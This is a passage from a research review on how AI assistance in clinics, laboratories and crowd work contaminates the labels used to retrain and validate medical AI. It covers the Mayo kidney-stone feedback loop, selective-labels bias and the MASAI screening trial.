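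The bias in the last row is the hardest to detect. If clinicians copy only the AI's "no disease" answers, its apparent sensitivity is 70%, below the true 80%, so the score would not look suspiciously high. The clinicians' labels record disease in only 10 of the 20 diseased eyes that the AI missed, whereas independent labels would have recorded it in 18. A model trained on the clinicians' labels learns that many of the missed eyes are healthy.

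### Where AI help improved the labels

Several experiments found that AI made readers more accurate. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, the inexperienced readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% with no change in specificity, and reading time fell by about a quarter. However, Kim and colleagues chose their scans for the AI's correct findings and false alarms, not for aneurysms it had missed.

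*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. Hall (2025) reports that the area under the curve was 4% higher, while sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That is efficient when the AI marks the right areas, but a cancer the AI misses may be in the areas they spent less time on.

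The mammography experiment gives a rough measure of the tradeoff between accurate and independent labels. The inexperienced readers would have classified an estimated 49% of cases correctly on their own. With suggestions that were right in 28 of the 40 test cases, they classified about 62% correctly. On the 12 cases with wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell from the estimated 49% to 20%.

### Differences from clinical practice

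All of these studies were short, and the researchers chose cases with far more AI errors than a working system would make. In a review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the results of Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues as signals that need confirmation. He warns against using the mammography figures to estimate the effect in routine screening.

The frequent errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Readers who notice many bad suggestions may become wary, in which case people who use a mostly reliable AI for years would copy its suggestions more often. But in the emissions study, the accuracy of the first three screens made no difference to how people treated the next seven, so trust may not build that quickly. The screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had little experience of reading with AI, and nobody knows whether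 practice would have made them more or less careful.

The readings also had no consequences for patients. In the veterinary study, the AI influenced readers less on critical (life-threatening) findings. Readers who saw the AI's flags at once reported 67% of flagged critical findings, compared with 65% for readers who answered before seeing them. For non-critical findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Higher stakes may therefore reduce copying, but Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results.

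Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained planted errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. In another experiment that the review cites, bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from AI or a human expert. An independent label may therefore also require that the reader hasn't seen a colleague's opinion.

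The experiments also left out legal liability, which the 2019 argument depends on. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. Under that pressure, a reader could judge a case independently and still record the AI's answer.

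## Records from clinics, laboratories and annotation work that already use AI

Records from working hospitals and laboratories show what happens to labels when staff use an AI every day. Unlike in the reader experiments, researchers can't choose how often the AI is wrong and don't know the right answers. The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory that tried to retrain its own model.

### A laboratory classifier that influenced its own labels

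*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), describes what Patrick Day and six co-authors called a label feedback loop in a *Clinical Chemistry* paper the same year. The laboratory had put a classification system into service, and the system's output influenced how staff classified samples. Those classifications then entered the retraining dataset, which affected how well the updated model appeared to perform.

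The review does not name the system, but it is almost certainly the Mayo Clinic's kidney-stone classifier. Six of the review's seven authors also worked on *AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release Improves Quality* (Day, Rokke and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of that classifier in use.

A kidney stone's composition affects its treatment. For example, doctors may make the urine more alkaline for a uric acid stone and more acidic for a struvite stone. To find the composition, the laboratory grinds the stone to powder and measures which wavelengths of infrared light it absorbs. One technologist interprets the resulting curve, and a second checks the interpretation. *Artificial Intelligence for Kidney Stone Spectra Analysis* (Day, Erdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms developed from the laboratory's archive of more than a million stones and a library of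 reference curves.

For a year from October 2020, the algorithms checked each result only after a technologist had reported it. Twice a week, a program listed the reported results that differed from the algorithms', and another technologist reviewed them. The algorithms agreed with the reported result for 73,388 of 81,517 stones (90.0%). The laboratory counted two results as agreeing if they named the same constituents in roughly similar proportions, and only 67.3% matched exactly. Reviewing the 8,129 disagreements uncovered 62 wrong reports, about one in 131. The laboratory corrected reports at nearly eight times the previous year's rate.

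The technologists reported their original readings before the algorithms ran, so the readings were independent labels. The laboratory could therefore see that agreement was lower in routine use than the 95.2% measured in the validation sample of 16,491 stones.

Since April 2023, according to Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Kidney stones*, the system has been able to release results for common or easy stones automatically, while a technologist reviews the harder ones. The trade publication Healthcare in Europe reports that the laboratory processed 20,000 stones in the first 90 days and was newly able to release 40% of them in bulk. The recorded result for those stones is the algorithm's answer.

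### How the loop could hide a better model

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad give no figure for the effect on the updated model's apparent performance, but the results from the checking year allow a rough estimate of how large it could be.

That year, 32,273 stones met the criteria for automatic release, and the algorithms disagreed with the technologists on 408 of them. They disagreed on 7,721 of the other 49,244 stones. Suppose the laboratory automatically releases the stones that meet the criteria, and the technologists adopt the algorithms' answer for some share of the disputed stones among the others. Suppose also that developers update the model so that it gives the technologists' original answer in half of those 7,721 cases and otherwise behaves as before.

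| Labels used for scoring | Old model's agreement | Updated model's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technologists' independent readings | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| Automatic release, no copying on harder stones | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Automatic release, 25% copying on harder stones | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| Automatic release, 60% copying on harder stones | 96.2% | 95.3% |

Automatic release alone makes little difference, because the algorithms and technologists rarely disagreed on easy stones. Most of the inflation comes from technologists copying answers on the harder ones. The old model gains a point from every copied answer, while the updated model loses one each time it corrects a copied answer. Above a copy rate of 50%, the laboratory would reject the update as worse than the old model. The copy rates of 25% and 60% come from the reader experiments with dog X-rays and mammograms, and nobody has published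 one for kidney stones.

The calculation treats the technologists' answers as correct, though they are sometimes wrong. But they were probably right in most of the disputes, since the reviewer found a reporting error in fewer than 1% of them during the year of checking.

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad conclude that laboratories may need independent datasets reviewed by people to evaluate later versions objectively. Mayo is well placed to do this because its archive contains many readings made before the system existed. Few hospitals have a comparable collection, and Mayo's would lose some of its value if the laboratory bought different instruments or changed its categories.

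### Radiotherapy outlines that staff corrected less

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the healthy organs on a scan so that the treatment plan can spare them. Software now draws these outlines, and radiographers correct them. The corrected outlines could be used to train the next version of the software.

In the pilot study *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues measured how much four radiographers at a cancer centre in Cyprus changed the software's outlines for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. They compared each automatic outline with the final one using the surface Dice score, the share of the two surfaces that lies within a set distance of each other. A score of 1 means that the radiographer moved no part of the outline by more than that distance.

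Staff edited 13 of the 14 structures less in routine use than in an earlier evaluation, done when the centre was commissioning the software. For the brain, one of the four radiographers corrected about as much as at commissioning, and the other three corrected less.

In July 2024, Doolan and colleagues showed the radiographers the interim results. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, meaning much heavier editing. A developer using this person's finished outlines as ground truth would have scored the software as nearly perfect before the radiographer saw the results and mediocre soon after.

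The fall does not show which outlines were better. The radiographer may have been overlooking errors before the meeting, or may have started making unnecessary changes once they knew someone was counting. Ten days of one person's work is also a small sample. The lower rate of editing in routine use has other possible explanations, such as different patients or the extra care people take when they are evaluating a product. Nobody drew the organs without seeing the software's outlines, so the study has no independent reference.

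It still shows that the amount of editing varies with the person and the circumstances, which makes it a poor measure of the software's accuracy. Doolan and colleagues recommend monitoring edits continuously, because periodic audits or repeated test cases may not reveal that staff have become less attentive.

### Warnings that change the outcome

The kidney stone and organ outline cases involve copied labels. St Michael's Hospital in Toronto has studied the other mechanism, in which a successful warning changes the outcome. Since October 2020, it has used CHARTWatch, a model that predicts which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines whether retraining the model on the hospital's own records was safe.

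Colacci and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and agreement was associated with further clinical action. To estimate how often an alert prevented the deterioration it predicted, they modelled rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and 10% best matched what they had observed.

Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without a warning, and the model catches 70 of them. If alerts prevent deterioration in 10% of those 70, the records will show 93 patients who deteriorated, 63 of whom the model caught, and 7 apparent false alarms. The model's measured sensitivity would fall from 70% to 68%. If alerts prevent deterioration in 50%, there would be 35 apparent false alarms, and measured sensitivity would fall to 54%.

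In the retraining analysis, CHARTWatch's estimated loss at each retraining was under 2% of the area under the curve, but the losses added up over time. This is the smallest estimate of the effect so far, and the only one based on what clinicians did after alerts from a deployed model. The retraining was simulated, so the loss is a forecast from 100 alerts at one hospital. It cannot be compared directly with the larger losses that Vaid and colleagues simulated, because those are losses in specificity.

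The team also tried removing every patient who had triggered an alert but had not deteriorated, and found that this might help. However, the model then learns nothing from its false alarms, because the hospital cannot distinguish those patients from the ones it saved.

### How much clinical text begins as an AI draft

The experiment by He and colleagues, in which models trained on one another's reports, matters in practice only if a lot of AI-written text is entering medical records, and it is. The fastest growth has been in ambient scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney, Gayre and colleagues, 2025) describes their use at the Permanente Medical Group, a large doctors' organisation in California, where more than 7,000 doctors used them in over 2.5 million patient visits in a little over a year.

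Some radiologists now write reports with an AI draft in view. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI-Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), by Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, compared 11,980 X-ray reports written this way in one hospital network with the same number written without a draft. The drafts cut the average time per report by about 15%, and reviewers of a sample found no difference in clinical accuracy. But a developer cannot treat the reports written with drafts as independent human readings, even if every one of them is correct.

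These figures come from individual organisations and do not give the share of all medical records that AI has helped to write. That share would be easier to estimate if records showed where their wording came from, but a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note becomes its author however much of the wording came from the software.

The law may not help much either. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to add a notice when generative AI writes a message to a patient about their health. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This is a sensible rule for protecting patients, since a professional has taken responsibility for the content. For training data it works the wrong way round, because text that a person has reviewed is exactly the text that a later developer will take for human judgment. (The rule covers messages to patients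 and not the notes in their records.)

Laboratories may have an easier task because a system such as Mayo's uses fixed criteria to choose which results to release automatically, so the laboratory can in principle identify them later. It is harder to record whether a technologist who reviewed a difficult stone reached the answer independently.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Developers often buy labels and sample text from online workers and assume the workers produce these themselves. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They asked 44 workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. To detect AI use, they trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and recorded keystrokes to see when workers pasted text instead of typing it.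 They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

The sample was small, and workers may be especially tempted to use a language model for summarising. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), a larger follow-up by the same group and others, found that the rate of language model use was about 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were of high quality but resembled one another. Workers who had been asked not to use AI left out more of the essential information, so a developer who wanted human summaries had to accept worse ones.

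Both experiments measured writing, and the rates for simple labelling tasks may differ. But if 30% of workers used a language model for labelling, and each decided independently whether to do so, a majority vote of five workers would not remove the problem. At least one of the five would have used a model in 83% of cases, and three or more, enough to decide the vote, in 16%. If 15% of workers used a model, they would hold a majority in under 3% of cases. Reducing AI use would therefore reduce these majorities more than proportionally.

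Schroeder and colleagues knew which workers had seen an AI's suggestions, but a developer who buys labels from a marketplace doesn't have that information and may be testing a model against its own answers.

### A baseline that may have moved

If labels from AI-assisted work are contaminated, the obvious remedy is to have professionals handle some cases without AI. Those cases also provide a baseline for how people perform without it. A colonoscopy study suggests that this baseline can change once people have become used to AI.

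Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and 22.4% (145 of 648) in colonoscopies that doctors performed without it in the three months after. The gap remained after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex.

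Over the same later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 colonoscopies that they performed with the AI. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the AI appears to help:

| Baseline | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same doctors' centres, same months | 22.4% | 25.3% | +2.9 points |
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% | 25.3% | −3.1 points |

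Both differences are small for samples of this size, so either could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the 6-point fall between the two unaided periods.

That fall does not prove that using AI made the doctors less skilled, because the study was observational and patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so tired or hurried doctors may have found less. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and only three months of exposure, so it cannot show whether the decline would continue, reverse or appear in less experienced doctors.

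The comparison within the later months has a stronger design, because the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI. But if exposure did weaken the doctors' unaided work, even a perfectly randomised comparison made after deployment will overstate what the AI adds, because the doctors working without it have come to rely on it. A hospital can check this only if it recorded how its staff performed before the AI arrived, and many will not have done so with this purpose in mind.

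The labels have a similar weakness. A reading made without the AI is independent of its output for that case, but the reader may be less accurate than those who produced the original training data. In the first section's example, less accurate independent readers made a good AI look worse, so the two effects would push its apparent accuracy in opposite directions, by amounts a hospital could not easily measure.

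### What nobody has yet documented

None of these studies documents a deployed model that became less accurate over successive versions because it learned from labels it had influenced. Showing this would require a model retrained at least once on such labels and a reference standard that no version had influenced. The kidney-stone laboratory comes closest, but the reported effect was on the updated model's apparent performance. The CHARTWatch losses are modelled estimates, and Doolan and colleagues did not retrain the contouring software.

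One reason for the gap may be that hospitals seldom retrain deployed models. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had developed and tested methods for updating clinical models mainly in research databases. A model that nobody retrains cannot degrade in this way, although its users may still copy its output. Publication bias may also contribute. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suspect that unsuccessful evaluations of commercial and locally developed systems often go unpublished, and they found few studies of laboratory AI in routine use.

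The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that accuracy does not decline, because a laboratory that tests each version of its AI against its recent records may see scores rise while accuracy falls. The lack of cases does count against the more confident predictions that decline is inevitable. The kidney-stone laboratory noticed its feedback loop and published a warning, so staff who look for the problem can sometimes find it.

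Regulators could make such checks routine. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, US Food and Drug Administration guidance lets makers of AI devices plan updates in advance, and covers how they will validate each change and assess its impact. The protection this offers against a feedback loop depends on whether people label the validation data without using the AI.

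## Outcomes and trials as a substitute for expert opinion

Developers can validate AI without relying on people's readings if later events show the correct answer. A biopsy can confirm a cancer whatever the radiologist thought of the scan, and deaths are recorded too. If such outcomes were known for every patient, developers could train and test AI against them, and a shortage of radiologists who read without AI would matter much less. This is the most serious objection to Froomkin and colleagues' argument, and it succeeds for some tasks.

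### Tasks with a prompt outcome

Surgery is the strongest case for using outcomes instead of expert opinion. The American College of Surgeons has a calculator that predicts death and complications after an operation from 21 facts known beforehand. Abou Mrad and colleagues give it as an example of a model that needed no expert panel to check it. Its developers had data on 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, including whether each one had died or had a complication. A hospital that doubts the calculator can compare the calculator's predictions with a few months of new results. This comparison leaves out patients whom surgeons turned away, because nobody knows how they would have fared.

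A recorded death also doesn't always show whether the patient could have recovered. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors have to judge who might recover. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could observe whether the brain would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or because something else, such as organ failure, intervened first. A model trained to treat these deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors give up on treatment, and its predictions can then become self-fulfilling.

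Shen and colleagues used expert opinion where stopping treatment had left a patient's outcome unknown. Three to five specialists had read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as a record of what experts believe, since no one can check them. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the others, so a test on known outcomes alone would have missed the difference.

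### Late outcomes and missing ones

Cancer screening has an outcome too, but it takes years to arrive. Breast cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due are called interval cancers, and screening programmes count them as a measure of quality. But an interval cancer does not prove that anyone made a mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that a reader may have overlooked the tumour, but that dense breast tissue may also have hidden it, or it may have shown only minor signs at the time.

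A developer who wants to label the earlier mammogram therefore still needs someone to look at it. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, tested an AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. The later diagnosis established that each woman had cancer but not whether the earlier image showed it, so two experienced radiologists had to agree on whether each image was clear, showed minimal signs or contained a cancer that the original readers had missed. Because all the women had gone on to develop cancer, hindsight may have helped the radiologists see it.

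For other tasks, such as diagnosing depression, no biopsy or later event can show whether the expert was right. When clinicians and patients disagreed in the records that Tonge and Adams studied, nothing else could show who was right. Suicide attempts are recorded events, but most depressed people never make one, so predicting attempts is a different task from diagnosing depression.

Legal advice has a similar problem. A client who accepts a settlement never learns what would have happened at trial, and a client who wins may have won despite bad advice. A court ruling is itself a human judgment, which AI may have influenced.

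Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions about a clinical note that have one right answer from questions on which good clinicians can disagree. Anyone with the transcript can check whether the note kept the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, but whether the note is complete enough is a matter of judgment. The paper cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI flagged possible problems and three academic urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, judged which flags were meaningful. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on which of them supplied the reference.

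### When the AI decides who gets a biopsy

Even a perfect test shows the truth only about people who take it. Suppose the AI from the first section, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, looks for a cancer that a biopsy can confirm. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the cancer, and doctors biopsy only the patients the AI flags.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient (170, all biopsied) | 80 | 90 |
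| AI clears the patient (830, none biopsied) | 20, none of them found | 810 |

The hospital knows of 80 cancers, and the AI flagged every one, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%. The 20 patients with missed cancers look healthy in the records, and retraining on those records will train the next model to clear similar patients. This happens even though every biopsy result is correct and none depends on anyone's opinion of the scan. The hospital can still trust the share of flagged patients who have cancer (80 of 170, or 47%), but that figure gives no information about the cancers the AI missed.

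The result changes if a clinician also reads the scans and can order biopsies. The clinician below has the accuracy assumed in the first section and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's.

| Who gets a biopsy | Biopsies | Cancers found | AI's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 80% |
| Patients whom the AI flags | 170 | 80 | 100% |
| Patients whom the AI or an independent clinician flags | 229 | 98 | 82% |
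| Patients whom the AI or a clinician who copies it in 70% of cases flags | 188 | 85 | 94% |
| Patients whom the AI flags, plus a random tenth of the rest | 253 | 82 | 80% |

*(The last row counts each cancer from the random tenth ten times.)*

The bias almost disappears when the clinician judges independently of the AI, but most of it returns when the clinician mostly copies the AI. The biopsy therefore replaces the radiologist's opinion about whether a patient with suspected cancer has it, but someone other than the AI still has to suspect cancer first.

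Random biopsies would work without a clinician, but 83 people whom the AI had cleared would undergo a procedure to find about two cancers, with a 12% chance of finding none. A harmless test is easier to justify. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial that offered a place to women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Women with low scores had no MRI, so the trial doesn't provide the same ground truth for them, and a cancer that both the radiologists and the AI had missed would be found only later.

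### The selective labels problem

Verification bias is a special case of what Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the selective labels problem. In many fields, a person's decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court if released on bail.

Missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with loan data as a graduate student. When the loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. In the opposite case, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 applicants and an AI would approve 70, including 50 of those 60. If 5 of the 50 defaulted, the AI's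 default rate could be anywhere from 7% to 36%, depending on how many of the other 20 would have defaulted.

In medicine, a model trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test can rank untested patients' risk worse than chance. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from an emergency department. The training patients had all undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, and the label was whether doctors then opened or bypassed an artery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models' area under the curve was 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, it was 0.38 to 0.48 for predicting a serious cardiac event in the next 30 days, where 0.5 is chance.

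A model trained on correct labels can still rank risks in the wrong order when doctors choose whom to test. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have heart disease, as do 250 of 1,000 with abnormal ECGs. Doctors test everyone with an abnormal ECG but only 100 of those with normal ones, chosen because of worrying symptoms or blood results, and those 100 include all 50 who are ill. In the test records, half of the patients with normal ECGs have heart disease, compared with a quarter of those with abnormal ECGs. A model given only the ECG therefore learns that a normal one means higher risk, although the true risks are 5% for normal ECGs and 25% for abnormal ones.

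Real data fit this explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained further models on a Chinese collection in which every patient had an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31 among the untested American patients. A model trained on blocked arteries, which usually change the ECG, scored 0.71. The events were an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, since some had other causes, but the 0.71 score shows that an ECG could predict them. In simulations, the reversal occurred only with both selective testing and disease that the ECG could not show.

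Proposed remedies tend to depend on human decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between decision-makers. If one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and another releases 80 of 100 similar ones, an algorithm can remove the 10 it considers riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. The researcher can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, because all of them were released and their outcomes are known. This works only while decision-makers differ, and a single AI that applied one threshold everywhere would end that variety, as Froomkin and colleagues feared.

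*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, assuming that their agreement reflects knowledge. The assumption fails if they agree because they all saw the same AI's answer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the model's score determines whose outcomes are observed.

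### What a randomised comparison can measure

Random assignment avoids part of the problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) propose randomly assigning cases to people who work with or without AI advice. People make every final decision, so the design can be used where law or caution rules out letting an AI decide alone.

Suppose each group contains 1,000 patients. Randomisation gives both groups about the same number of cancers, though nobody knows the number. If doctors with AI find 70 cancers and doctors without it find 60, the doctors with AI have missed about 10 fewer, whatever the total. D'Amour shows that the same reasoning lets researchers weigh missed cases against false alarms.

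A trial of doctors working with AI cannot measure exactly how accurate the AI is alone, because nobody investigates patients whom the AI would have flagged but the doctors cleared. Researchers can only set upper and lower limits on the AI's accuracy. A hospital that wants to remove its doctors from the process therefore cannot rely on such a trial.

### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial of breast screening is the best evidence that outcomes can substitute for expert opinion. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned women who came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022 to be screened with or without AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group with AI and 52,872 in the group without.

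In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which was standard practice. In the other arm, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so their readings were not independent labels. Independent labels were unnecessary because the trial counted cancers that doctors had confirmed and followed the women for two years to find those that screening had missed.

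Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis, which an expert panel cites in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
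| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce, and Gommers said the study "was not powered to show superiority" (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

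The higher sensitivity in the AI arm may also partly reflect overdiagnosis. Screening found about 75 more cancers in that arm, but it had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the arms similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones had undiagnosed counterparts in the control arm. Some of those will be found at a later screening. Others may grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and detecting such cancers is overdiagnosis, even though it raises the measured sensitivity. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would be better evidence, because women in the AI arm should have fewer cancers next time if the AI found them early.

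MASAI nevertheless shows that an AI can still be checked once radiologists read with it. Two radiologists had missed the 93 or so interval cancers in the control arm, so counting interval cancers revealed misses by humans alone as well as those made with AI. The closed loop that Froomkin and colleagues describe does not arise in a screening programme that runs such a trial.

### What the trial needed

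The control arm needed enough radiologists to read nearly 53,000 mammograms twice without AI. Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, describes breast radiology as a speciality in short supply. In 2021, the control arm could continue normal practice. If hospitals had already halved their reading staff, the researchers would have had to restore that staff for the control arm. The Polish colonoscopy results also suggest that radiologists used to AI might make a weaker control arm.

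The trial also took nearly five years, from the first woman's assignment in April 2021 to the final report in January 2026. An interim analysis of 80,033 women came much earlier, but according to Sánchez it found detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference just short of statistical significance, and it could not yet address interval cancers.

Trial size is another limit, because interval cancers are rare. If the true rates were exactly those MASAI observed, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 590,000 women in each arm, about 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial is not possible for conditions with rarer outcomes or fewer patients, so the 2019 argument still largely applies to them.

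### Whether an AI-free arm stays ethical and lawful

Researchers may normally randomise patients only while there is real uncertainty about which arm is better, a condition known as equipoise. Before MASAI, that condition was easy to meet. ecancer reports that the MASAI researchers now think the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes. A programme that adopts AI on this basis will find it harder to ask women to accept a reading without it.

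The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, generally requires researchers to compare a new method with the best proven one. It allows exceptions for compelling methodological reasons, but only if patients who receive less than the best proven care face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. A missed cancer is a serious harm, so the need for clean data would probably not justify withholding an AI known to find more of the dangerous cancers.

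Whether MASAI established that is debatable. The reduction in interval cancers could have been due to chance, and overdiagnosis may explain some of the extra detections. An ethics committee could therefore reasonably allow another trial with an AI-free arm, particularly in a country with different equipment or patients, or for a substantially different AI. Each further trial that favoured AI would weaken the case for an AI-free arm.

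The legal risk of running a trial arm in which readers work without AI depends on how courts define the standard of care. If courts come to require AI, as Froomkin and colleagues predict, a hospital that assigned patients to that arm would be giving them care that could count as negligent outside a trial. Ethical approval and informed consent would help the hospital's defence but may not remove the risk, and hospitals and their insurers might refuse to take part. The malpractice pressure that makes independent readers scarce would then also discourage the trials that could show whether those readers are needed. Berz's narrower view of the duty to use AI leaves more room for such an arm.

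Some designs avoid withholding AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Every woman had the benefit of the AI, and the radiologists' first readings remained independent. However, this design does not reduce the radiologists' work, which is what makes AI attractive to hospitals.

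### Whether one version's trial covers the next

MASAI tested one way of using one AI system. A developer who releases a new version every year would have released four more by the time the final results appeared. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of conventional trials. They add that the definition of the outcome can also change during a trial. In 2016, experts changed the ground truth for sepsis when international guidelines redefined it from a set of inflammatory signs to organ dysfunction, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

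Comparing each version only with its predecessor is simpler, but it can hide a gradual decline. Suppose each trial accepts a new version with up to 20% more interval cancers than the last. Starting from MASAI's 1.55 per 1,000, a second version could reach almost 1.86, already above the 1.76 for two radiologists without AI. A third could reach 2.2. Each version would pass its trial, and only an arm without AI would show that the programme had become worse than the one it replaced.

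Fosset and colleagues recommend more flexible designs. A platform trial runs under one continuing protocol, and researchers can add new versions as arms and retire old ones. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the AI and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. This is fairer when all the hospitals want the AI, and it controls for changes over time, but by the end every hospital has the AI, so none can serve as a comparison for the next version. A platform trial can keep an arm without the AI if equipoise lasts, though Fosset and colleagues acknowledge that equipoise is difficult to maintain as algorithms change.

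Monitoring is cheaper than a trial, and they recommend it for every deployed model. They also warn that tracking patients' outcomes after deployment "lacks a counterfactual comparator", meaning it cannot show how the same patients would have fared without the AI. Their worked example of an update includes a seven-day test in which the new version runs without staff seeing its output. That may suit a sepsis model, whose predictions can be checked against outcomes within days. For a mammography AI, almost no interval cancers would appear within seven days, so the test would have to rely on radiologists' readings.

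In the same example, when a sepsis model begins to fail in patients aged 70 or over, the hospital switches off its alerts for them and returns them to ordinary care. In a related proposal, developers retrain the model on data collected during such a pause. These data come from patients whose doctors saw no alert, so they could not be collected if the model ran permanently. The pause provides them only after a failure has become visible, and only if staff can still recognise sepsis without the alerts.

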